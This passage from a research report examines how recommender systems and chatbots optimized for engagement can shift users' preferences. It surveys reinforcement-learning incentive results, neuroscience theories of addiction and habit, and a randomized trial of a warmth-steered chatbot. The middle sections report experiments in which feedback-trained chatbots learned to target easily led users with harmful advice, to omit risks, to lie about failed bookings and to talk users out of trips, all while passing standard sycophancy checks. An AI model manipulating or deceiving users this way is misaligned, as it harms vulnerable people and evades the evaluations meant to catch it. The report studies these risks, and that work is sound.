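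Meta's character chatbots also combine single-reply training with selection by return visits. But in Krueger's tests, the problem was worst with large populations and frequent selection. Meta chose between 15 successive versions, which is much weaker selection.

### Chatbots that learn whom to please

A chatbot can adapt to individual users more closely than a feed can because it writes each reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI later added for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers used each round of ratings to train the next version.

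In the main experiment, users asked the chatbot about personal problems. Of these users, 98% rated sound advice highly. The other 2%, whose background descriptions suggested they were easily led, gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful choices. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful choices, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

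Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. An A/B test could also favor such a model without revealing why. If 2% of users became ten percentage points more likely to return, the overall return rate would rise by only 0.2 points. A large company has the roughly 940,000 users per group needed to detect a rise from 60% to 60.2%, but the result would not identify the users responsible.

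Each conversation in this experiment had only one reply, so training could not reward the model for changing what a user would want later. Instead, the model learned to exploit a susceptibility some users already had. In a separate two-turn experiment, undecided users asked whether to do something risky. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take the risk and give the model better ratings afterward. This is closer to planned influence, but the researchers had assumed that users who took the risk would enjoy it, and they describe the setup as unrealistic.

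### Whose preferences should count

To stop a system from causing bad changes in preferences, someone has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user called Alice who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may earn more reward by easing her worries about her health. Alice ends up happy with a diet she once wanted to avoid. Her earlier self would object, so her satisfaction isn't enough to decide whether the change was bad.

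Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function, which assigns a score to each action. Carroll and colleagues use a reward function *R*_θ that depends on θ, everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they judge the action. If the system can change θ, its designers have to choose which θ to use when scoring its actions. Recommenders that count clicks as they happen use the person's θ at each moment.

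Carroll and colleagues prove that this choice can create an incentive to influence people. Their theorem covers a simplified case with two states of mind, where a person can move from the first to the second but not back. If the person produces a higher long-run average reward after the change, every optimal strategy changes them once the horizon is long enough. The click example at the start of this section meets the condition because 0.9 is greater than 0.6.

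They compared eight possible objectives and found a drawback in every one. The table lists those that differ in whose judgment counts.

| Preferences that judge the outcome | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences | Rewards any influence they end up approving of |
| Their initial preferences | Can lock them into views they would have outgrown |
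| Their natural preferences | Gives up on helping them develop beyond their natural course |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All the preferences they could come to have | May rule out every action except doing nothing |

Relying on initial preferences doesn't even remove the incentive to influence people. In another example, Derek most wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that helps him become one turns him into someone who is unhappy with the result.

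The numbers in the click example fit someone who learned to love opera as well as someone who was drawn into betting, so they can't be used alone to distinguish education from manipulation. Franklin and colleagues look at how a preference formed. They cite the view that hidden influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want something, whereas learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. Clicks contain no information about how a preference formed, so an optimizer that receives only clicks can't take it into account.

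In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose treating people's wishes about how they may change as limits on what a system can do, rather than as something for it to maximize. One limit caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments. Another caps how much the person, looking back, would have preferred a different course. On its own, this second limit would allow what happened to Alice, because it relies on the person's final preferences, so Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far a system can shift preferences and beliefs. Their proposal is an outline, and applying it would require much better information about people's values than companies get from their logs.

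### Remedies and their costs

In the click example, a penalty on preference shifts would work as follows. After the shift, each session earns 0.9, but the same items would have been worth only 0.3 to the user under their natural preferences. The distance is therefore 0.6 per session. If the designers subtract this distance with a weight of *ν*, each later session counts as

0.9 − 0.6*ν*.

Once *ν* reaches 0.5, shifting tastes yields no more than the 0.6 from leaving them alone. But the penalty applies equally to someone who came to love opera and is glad of it. It also requires an accurate estimate of how tastes would shift naturally, and a company using it has to accept lower engagement.

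*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward for influence instead of penalizing it. Designers choose a default action and predict how the user's preferences would develop after it. They then score every other action as if preferences had followed that path, but count its other effects as usual. In the click example, pushing the new topic would score 0.3 per session forever, compared with 0.6 for serving existing tastes, so the system would not gain by pushing it over any horizon. The system has no incentive to change preferences or to keep them fixed.

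Preferences can still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues assume that such accidental changes are unlikely to be harmful, but feedback loops like the one with cooking videos make this doubtful. Experiments also mostly can't measure effects that run through one particular route once those effects extend over several steps. Designers would therefore have to rely on a causal model of their users, and an error in the model could restore the incentive to change preferences.

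A company could also store a model of each person's preferences and reward the recommender for the engagement that this model predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if the person then develops an interest in politics on their own, the recommender won't adapt to it. Updating the model from the person's behavior solves this problem, but the model will then also reflect the recommender's influence on that behavior.

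Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, calculate what such anchoring to the past might cost users of personal assistants. In their model, the values that best suit a person's circumstances change at a steady speed *v*. The person adapts to them at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its record of the person's values at rate *λ*. Meanwhile, the assistant pulls the person back toward that record with strength *α*. The person ends up lagging behind their circumstances by

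*v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*).

With the paper's default settings (*α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 40*v*, whereas it would be 20*v* without the assistant's pull.

The person may not notice, because the gap between their values and the assistant's record stays at *v*/*λ* however strong the pull is. In the model, this gap determines whether they keep using the assistant. The probability of use is

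exp(−*g*(1 − *s*)*d*²),

where *d* is the gap, *g* is the person's sensitivity to it and *s* is how far sycophancy disguises it. With *g* = 5 and *d* = 0.5, the probability is 29% without sycophancy and 78% with *s* = 0.8.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which the person and the assistant agree with each other and use remains high, but both become poorly suited to the world. This pattern would make mutual domestication harmful, and it arises even when the assistant doesn't plan to keep its user. But their model assumes that some set of values suits people best at any given time, and nobody has fitted it to data from real users.

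Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many sessions, but it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and according to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how a short-horizon recommender can underserve one group of users until they lose interest. A system with a longer horizon might give that group more exposure at first to increase their engagement later. That could be fairer to them, but it also gives up present engagement to change future behavior, as in the click example.

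Krueger and colleagues tried to keep their programs myopic by moving them between separate copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

Williams and colleagues had similarly mixed results with chatbots. Adding conventional safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in a booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began subtly talking users out of their trips.

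### Whether deployed systems can do this

A real recommender might have an incentive to change its users but lack the ability. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple learning method because, with enough training, it is certain to find the best strategy. The more complex versions that companies use have no such guarantee and could settle on a strategy that doesn't change users' opinions. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots over conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behavior did not clearly increase compared with training over one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

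Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who adjust how much recommended content they consume. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting their opinions. This protection depends on people reacting to the influence, and they have little reason to react to a change in taste that feels like their own.

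Slow changes in taste also require long plans. If the shift in the click example takes *k* sessions instead of three, the two strategies break even when

0.3*k* + 0.9(*n* − *k*) = 0.6*n*,

or *n* = 2*k*. With one session a day, a taste that takes six months to develop would pay off only for a system that planned more than a year ahead. In a system that discounts later sessions, *γ* would have to be above about 0.996. The recommender would also have to learn, from noisy data, that videos it showed in January caused clicks in July.

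At least one large company, Kuaishou, already has the kind of objective this requires, because its retention system optimizes over many sessions. Experiments on real feeds are needed to tell whether such a system changes users' tastes or only finds better videos. A feedback loop, however, doesn't require optimizing over many sessions. In the cooking example, a two-point lead grew to 22 points because the recommender chose the most likely next click 20 times in a row.

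## How repeated reward becomes wanting and habit

A recommender can gain by shifting people's tastes only if repeated exposure changes what they want. The simulations assume that it does. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several mechanisms for this change, most of them while studying addiction. The mechanisms differ in how they would affect a person's enjoyment, urges and routines with continued use.

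### Learning from surprise

People learn most from a reward they did not expect. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. If it drops two cans for the price of one, you become more willing to put money in it. If it drops the one can you paid for, you have nothing to learn, though you still enjoy the drink.

The reward prediction error measures this kind of surprise:

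δ = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now).

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(now) is the future reward the learner expected a moment ago, and *V*(next) is the future reward they expect from the situation they have just reached. As in the earlier models, *γ* gives later rewards less weight. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to *V*(now). This fraction is called the learning rate.

Suppose opening an app always brings a reward of 1, no later reward follows, and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first visit the error is 1, so the expected value rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second visit the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. After ten visits the value is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the error has fallen to about 0.35. After 50 visits the error is close to zero.

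In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this equation. The neurons fired in bursts when a monkey received juice unexpectedly, but not when a cue had predicted the juice. They also fire less when a reward is worse than predicted, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010). In *Updating dopamine reward signals*, Schultz (2013) adds that the signal reflects how much the reward is worth to the individual, not its physical size. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this account of dopamine one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy".

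With learning, the dopamine response moves from the reward to whatever predicts it. Suppose a notification arrives without warning and the app's reward always follows. If we ignore discounting, after ten visits the notification produces a prediction error of 0.65 and the reward produces only 0.35. Eventually the notification triggers almost the whole response.

The same process teaches people which bakery has good bread, so none of this is a sign of harm. The expected value rises toward the true reward and stops there. A person who learns this way returns to an app only as much as its rewards justify, and uses it less if it gets worse.

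### An error that learning cannot cancel

Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) describes how a drug could break this limit. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the person expected the drug. In simplified form, the error becomes

δ = max[*r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now) + *D*, *D*],

where *D* is the chemical surge. Because of the second *D*, the error can never fall below the surge, however well the person predicts the drug. Without it, the drug would act like a slightly larger reward, and the learned value would settle at *r* + *D*.

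Redish's simulations used *r* = 1 and *D* = 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learned value passes 1 after 36 doses. Every further dose adds 0.0025, so the value reaches 2 after another 400 doses, although the drug is no more rewarding than at the start. As the value grows, a fixed cost matters less, so the model predicts that experienced users become less sensitive to price. Redish thought it highly unlikely that value really grows without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses. Adding this compensation to the model kept the values finite but produced similar behavior.

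The evidence for this model is mixed. The model predicts that an experienced user's dopamine rises at the cue and again at the drug, and researchers have observed this in rats trained with cocaine. But Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, describes tests in humans as more equivocal. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) reports that rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, even though cocaine raises their dopamine far more than sweet drinks do. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) still calls a persistent drug-induced error "a leading hypothesis" for the power of drug cues.

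Feeds and chatbots affect the dopamine system through sight and sound rather than chemically, and the brain can learn to expect their rewards. If a chatbot praises every message, the praise becomes predictable and the prediction error it produces should fade. Better videos in a feed increase the reward, *r*, and the user's expectations rise to match.

A positive prediction error can persist without a drug if the product keeps improving. If the reward grows by 0.01 with each visit, the expectation of a user with a learning rate of 0.1 always lags the reward by 0.1. A recommender that improves as it collects data about its user could have this effect for a while. But the user's expectation remains below the real reward, so the user is not overvaluing the product.

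People might overvalue a product if they learned more from good surprises than from disappointments. Clark describes a later model by Redish and colleagues in which gamblers explain their losses away instead of learning from them. Suppose half the videos in a feed are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. Someone who learns at a rate of 0.1 from hits and 0.05 from misses ends up valuing each video at about 0.67, although the average is 0.5. This excess soon stops growing, unlike the value of the drug in Redish's earlier model.

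*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2021) simulates a third possibility, in which the trouble begins when someone tries to stop. The simulated person takes ten steps, such as leaving work, catching a train and ordering a beer, to reach a reward. After years of doing this without hesitation, the person's brain represents each step only by how close it usually is to the beer.

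The person then starts resisting, with a 75% chance of holding back at each step. The delays lower the expected value of the whole routine, including its last step. But the beer is as good as ever, so each lapse brings a positive prediction error for as long as the person keeps resisting. If the brain valued each step separately, learning would cancel the error.

Someone who has opened a feed every evening for years might be in a similar position. But the simulation assumes this rigid representation of a routine and does not show that people form one. Of these mechanisms, this one is the closest to Redish's drug, and it needs a long-established routine rather than any special property of the product.

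### Wanting without liking

A high learned value makes a person pursue something, but not necessarily enjoy it. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge and colleagues tested this by watching the faces of rats, which, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount experiments in which neither blocking dopamine with drugs nor destroying 98–99% of it in the relevant brain areas changed rats' reactions to sweetness. The rats that had lost their dopamine never ate or sought any reward voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not make them show more pleasure in it. Robinson and Berridge therefore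 distinguish wanting, which depends on dopamine, from liking. *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* (2026) links liking to the brain's own opioid system.

In a more extreme experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

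People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, provide related evidence. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Without medication, patients are less likely than other people to have such problems. Patients could already gamble and shop before they took the drugs, so the change in their brains probably explains the urges.

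According to incentive-sensitization theory, which Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993, repeated, intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to drug cues for months or years. Wanting then grows out of proportion to liking, even if liking doesn't fall. In one ten-year study, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

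*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) argues that wanting also depends on the state of the brain when a cue appears. Stress or hunger can therefore strengthen an urge immediately, whereas a learner that relies only on prediction errors needs new experience first.

An older theory holds that people keep taking drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Their own theory is also contested. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026), they defend it against researchers who argue that opioid use does not require these dopamine systems.

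Robinson and Berridge designed the theory to explain drug addiction, so applying it to feeds and chatbots is a larger step. They now think that some vulnerable people can become sensitized without a drug, through repeated contact with the thing they pursue. They cite unusually strong brain responses to relevant cues in compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behavior. These comparisons between groups can't show whether the activity caused the response or whether people who already responded strongly were more likely to develop the problem.

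### Habits and the devaluation test

Someone may open an app out of habit, without wanting anything from it. In psychology, a habit is an action that a situation triggers automatically after enough repetition, regardless of how much the person now values the result. Robinson and Berridge cite an old example of a man who had just finished an apple and was telling a visitor that eating one was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that he was smoking as he spoke. He was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had done it without noticing.

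The standard way to detect a habit is to make the result worthless and see whether the action continues. A researcher might train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing it with sickness. During the test, the lever delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it. If the rat carries on pressing instead of slowing down, it was acting out of habit rather than for the food.

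Researchers also use the test with people. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a study of 72 people with cocaine dependence and 53 without. Participants learned to earn points toward money or avoid an electric shock, and the researchers then reduced the value of some outcomes. Shimomura and colleagues report that people with addictions often do respond when an outcome loses its value, though results vary and can differ between rewards and punishments. The wider evidence doesn't support a simple shift from choice to habit.

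Robinson and Berridge have two objections to habit as an explanation of addiction. People who keep seeking a reward after it has been devalued may do so because of an unusually strong urge, so persistence alone doesn't prove habit. And people with addictions often find ingenious new ways to get money and drugs, which a fixed routine can't explain.

Researchers could run a similar test with a feed by telling one group that an app will have no new posts for the next two hours, telling another group nothing, and counting how often each opens it. If the first group opens the app just as often, its visits don't depend on what people expect to find. To separate habit from a strong urge, the researchers could also move the app's icon. A small obstacle should interrupt an automatic action, but someone with a strong urge would look for the app.

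### Unpredictable rewards

Critics often compare feeds to slot machines because the next item may or may not be worth seeing. If a reward of 1 arrives with probability *p*, its average value is *p*. Its uncertainty, measured by the variance, is

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is greatest when the reward comes half the time. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (2014) reports that dopamine activity follows both quantities. It also responds to uncertainty itself, and this response is strongest at 50%.

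Uncertainty can make a cue more attractive than its average value justifies. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that were drawn more strongly to a cue that predicted food half the time than to one that always predicted it. Uncertain rewards also made rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later, much as earlier drug use does. Prediction errors continue under these conditions too. With a 50% reward, the error is +0.5 when the reward arrives and −0.5 when it doesn't, so the errors average zero and don't keep raising the learned value as the drug in Redish's model does.

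Psychologists distinguish ratio schedules, in which rewards depend on how many times someone acts, from interval schedules, in which rewards become available after some time. Scrolling is closer to a ratio schedule because each swipe brings another item. Checking for likes is closer to an interval schedule because likes accumulate whether or not someone looks.

Any recommender that sometimes guesses wrong rewards people unpredictably, even if no one designed it to. If its share of good videos rises from 50% to 90%, the variance in reward falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If uncertainty were the main attraction, this improvement would make the feed less compelling, which a company could check in an A/B test. A ban on unpredictable rewards, like the one legislators dropped from California's SB 243, would not cover uncertainty that comes from ordinary errors.

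### Reward learning in social media posts

The best behavioral evidence comes from people who post on social media. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest belonged to forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers modeled posting for likes in the same way as an animal pressing a lever for food.

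In their model, people decide how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version of this trade-off, a person who waits for a time *τ* pays an effort cost of *C*/*τ* and loses *Rτ* in likes, where *R* is the average rate of reward. The best waiting time is then

*τ* = √(*C*/*R*),

so a 1% rise in the reward rate should shorten the wait by about 0.5%.

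On Instagram, a 1% rise in the estimated reward rate went with a 0.34% (about five minutes) shorter wait. People waited about 18% (eight hours) less when the rate was high for them than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. For about 70% of Instagram users, the learning model fitted better than a model in which likes had no effect.

These correlations could have other causes, such as a holiday that produces both better photographs and more frequent posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The researchers controlled the number of likes, which seemed to come from other participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post received 0–9 likes than when it received 10–19. So getting more likes can cause people to post sooner, at least over a few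 minutes.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models using data from 2,696 Twitter users and found that reward learning only partly explained their posting. The best models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at the same pace, and they fitted better than Lindström's model. A version in which people learned more from good surprises than from bad ones fitted best in the first sample but not in the second, so the study provides little evidence for this bias, which could lead people to overvalue a feed.

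People who posted more often relied more on repetition, but that reliance explained only about 1% of the variation in how often they posted. A steady pace also doesn't prove habit in the sense of the devaluation test, because someone who posts every morning for work would show the same pattern. Turner and colleagues found no link between their measures of learning or habit and people's wellbeing. The participants had volunteered through a website about happiness, and the data are correlational.

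Both studies show that ordinary learning helps explain real behavior online, but not that the platforms altered what people want. Most of the likes in the platform data came from other people, and posting is quite different from watching a feed. A researcher could apply the same models to scrolling or to messages sent to a chatbot, but would first have to decide what counts as the reward.

### The case against calling it addiction

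*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that half of Americans consider themselves addicted to their phones. A clinical diagnosis of addiction requires more than heavy use or a person's own description.

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, placed gambling disorder in the same category as drug addictions, making it the first behavioral addiction there. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine symptoms. The manual listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further research, but the World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, recognizes gaming disorder. That diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year and with serious effects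 on their life. Spending several hours a day on a feed would not by itself meet criteria like these.

Persistence despite bad consequences can't settle whether a behavior is a disorder either. Redish's 2021 chapter mentions the gymnast Kerri Strug, who performed an Olympic vault on a sprained ankle, and the poet Osip Mandelstam, who continued to write after Stalin had sent him to the gulag. People admire both. Redish draws on Jerome Wakefield's idea of a psychiatric disorder as a harmful dysfunction. On this view, something in the person must fail to work as it should, and that failure must cause harm. Researchers can investigate the dysfunction, but a society has to decide what counts as harm.

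Defining addiction without requiring dysfunction would turn many ordinary habits and enthusiasms into disorders. It could also direct attention to treating users when changing the product might be the better remedy. But a definition requiring severe harm would miss the small increases in use that A/B tests can detect, because hardly anyone affected would meet the criteria.

A "dopamine hit" is weak evidence of addiction because ordinary rewards raise dopamine too. Clark cites measurements in rats showing that food raised dopamine by 37%, while intravenous stimulants raised it at least fivefold. Lindström and colleagues cite human brain scans showing that likes engage much the same mechanisms as food or money. Such scans show that people find likes rewarding, but they don't show that anything has gone wrong.

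Scans of heavy users are more relevant but harder to interpret. Shimomura and colleagues cite studies of excessive gaming and internet use that reported changes in the dopamine system like those in drug addiction. Clark mentions that adolescents who regularly play video games have more gray matter in some brain areas. These findings are correlations, so the differences may have existed before the heavy use began.

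Research on gambling gives reason for caution, because a behavioral addiction can look quite different in the brain from a drug addiction. People with drug addictions usually have fewer available dopamine receptors of one type, but four studies found no such difference in people with gambling disorder. In another study, amphetamine released more dopamine in 12 men with gambling disorder than in healthy men, whereas it usually releases less in people addicted to stimulants.

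To show that a feed or chatbot sensitizes people, researchers would have to assign the product at random, scan people before and after use, and compare their responses to its cues with their responses to other rewards. A single scan of devoted users could not separate the product's effects from the reasons they chose it. For many questions about products, behavior is also more direct evidence than a brain scan. In their trial, for example, Kirk and colleagues used people's ratings and behavior to look for a gap between wanting and liking over four weeks. Economists can also estimate self-control problems in phone use without deciding whether anyone is addicted.

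### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about what happens as people continue to use a product and when it gets worse.

| Theory | Use or urges over time | Enjoyment | If the product gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | Level off once expectations are accurate | Broadly matches use | Use falls as people learn |
| Redish's drug model | Keep growing with each use | Need not grow | Use falls less among longer-term users |
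| Incentive sensitization | Urges grow, especially near cues | Stays level or falls | Urges persist and can return after months away |
| Habit | Use becomes steady and automatic | Has little effect on use | Use continues in familiar settings |
| Relief from withdrawal | Use grows to prevent distress | Gives way to relief | Use continues until the distress fades |

Usage data alone can't distinguish these theories, because people could keep returning under any of them. Researchers need repeated measures of enjoyment and urges, preferably with a comparison group. If people report less enjoyment but still use the product as often, either habit or sensitization could explain it. Making the product slightly harder to reach would help distinguish the two, because people act on a strong urge even when it takes effort.

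During a break from the product, distress that peaks early and then fades suggests withdrawal, while an urge that returns weeks later at the sound of a notification suggests sensitization. Neither pattern would be convincing evidence if the person had simply lost something useful, such as a chatbot that held months of their work.

The people who tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o were not acting out of habit, because the task took deliberate effort. They clearly wanted the model, but they also said they liked it, so their efforts are not evidence that wanting had become separate from liking.

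## What trials of chatbots and AI companions found

In the spring of 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people in Britain to different chatbots and asked them the same questions before and after, to test whether a chatbot changes what people want. Of the trials so far, theirs comes closest to measuring a preference shift, and it also tests whether people can want a chatbot more while liking it less. Other experiments measured how long people stayed, whether they expected to return or how lonely they felt.

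### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied one trait, relationship-seeking, which they defined to include humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of being invested in the user. Written instructions can make a model behave this way, but a user can talk the model out of following them, so the researchers used a steering vector instead.

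A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + *λv*,

where *v* is the vector and *λ* is a strength that the researchers choose. To find *v*, they used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Training adjusted *v* until adding it favored the relationship-seeking replies and subtracting it favored the others.

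The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at steering strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved normally, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 1 it was at its most relationship-seeking. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily warmer as the strength increased, with little loss of coherence. The setting was hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, steered models moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with about 4 points for models following written instructions.

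The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. People in the trial may therefore have been responding partly to a chatbot that agreed with them more.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults for the trial to match the UK population by age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Each participant talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned topics at random, either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Around nine in ten people completed the four weeks, and the dropout rate did not depend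 on which version they had. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

### Liking and sadness over four weeks

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from boring to engaging on a 100-point scale. The warmer versions (strengths 0.5 and 1) scored 11 points higher than the colder ones (−0.5 and −1) after the first session, but only 4 points higher after the twentieth. Over that period, ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 in total. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the colder versions more engaging over time.

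People found the warmer and colder versions equally helpful throughout. They enjoyed the warmer version more after the first conversation, but the difference was smaller a month later, so a company that asked for ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated the long-term difference.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through what they call separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the warmer versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones, though this difference was barely statistically significant. Over the same period, participants came to feel less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions.

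Sadness when conversations end is a doubtful measure of wanting, which Robinson and Berridge describe as a drive to seek something out. A reader can be sad to finish a novel because it was good. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose both their daily conversations and a routine they were paid for. The researchers also scheduled the conversations, so the trial couldn't measure how often people would have opened the chatbot on their own.

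Another weekly statement, about wishing to talk to the chatbot between sessions, comes closer to measuring wanting. Kirk and colleagues combined it with a question about using the chatbot's information or advice, and the warmer versions scored 2.7 points higher on the combined measure, less than half the gap in sadness.

The trial tested behavior once, at the end, when participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left. The goodbye rate did not differ significantly between the warmer and colder versions, because the coldest chatbot also received many farewells. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

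### A greater appetite for AI companionship

The best evidence of a preference shift comes from a question participants answered before the trial and at the end. They rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in the future, from "never" to "certainly". After adjusting for their first answers, participants who used a warmer version scored 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who used a colder one (margin of error 3.2 to 8.5 points). Because the versions were randomly assigned, the chatbots almost certainly caused the difference. The question was about AI companionship in general, so the effect went beyond missing one particular chatbot.

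Talking about personal matters had a larger effect than warmth did, raising the score by 7.5 points compared with debating policy. A company could therefore increase demand for companionship by encouraging personal conversations, even without changing the chatbot's manner.

The 5.83-point difference is between two groups of chatbot users, so it does not show how much the chatbots changed either group's preferences. Warm chatbots may have attracted people to AI companionship, cold ones may have put them off, or both. To estimate how preferences would have shifted without a chatbot, the trial would have needed a group randomly assigned to use none.

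The single-session participants are the closest substitute. A month later, the warmth of their one conversation had made no measurable difference to their interest in AI companionship, which suggests that the effect requires repeated exposure. Their interest was also lower overall than among people who had talked to a chatbot every weekday. But Kirk and colleagues ran the two studies separately and didn't randomly assign people between them. They also didn't ask the single-session group about future companionship at the start, so they couldn't adjust for any pre-existing difference.

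People who felt sadder when the conversations ended were more likely to expect to seek AI companionship later. Kirk and colleagues consider this consistent with a self-reinforcing cycle of demand, in which using a chatbot makes people want to use one more. One would also expect this correlation if some people were simply fonder of chatbots than others and both answers reflected that. People also don't always do what they intend, so a record of which products participants used over the following months would be better evidence.

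People in the trial who had used the warmer versions also placed their chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, an effect that did not appear after a single session. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. People thought the warmer versions remembered more, even when those versions had no memory.

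### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5. People liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it at full strength, perhaps because they found strong displays of emotion from a machine off-putting. Addictive drugs usually create more dependence at higher doses, so this result counts against comparing warmth to an addictive drug.

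A company running A/B tests on several degrees of warmth would probably reject the most effusive version and keep one near the peak. The trial can't confirm this, because its participants couldn't choose when to return. But Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28, slightly closer to the peak than to zero, though zero is only the normal behavior of one Llama model.

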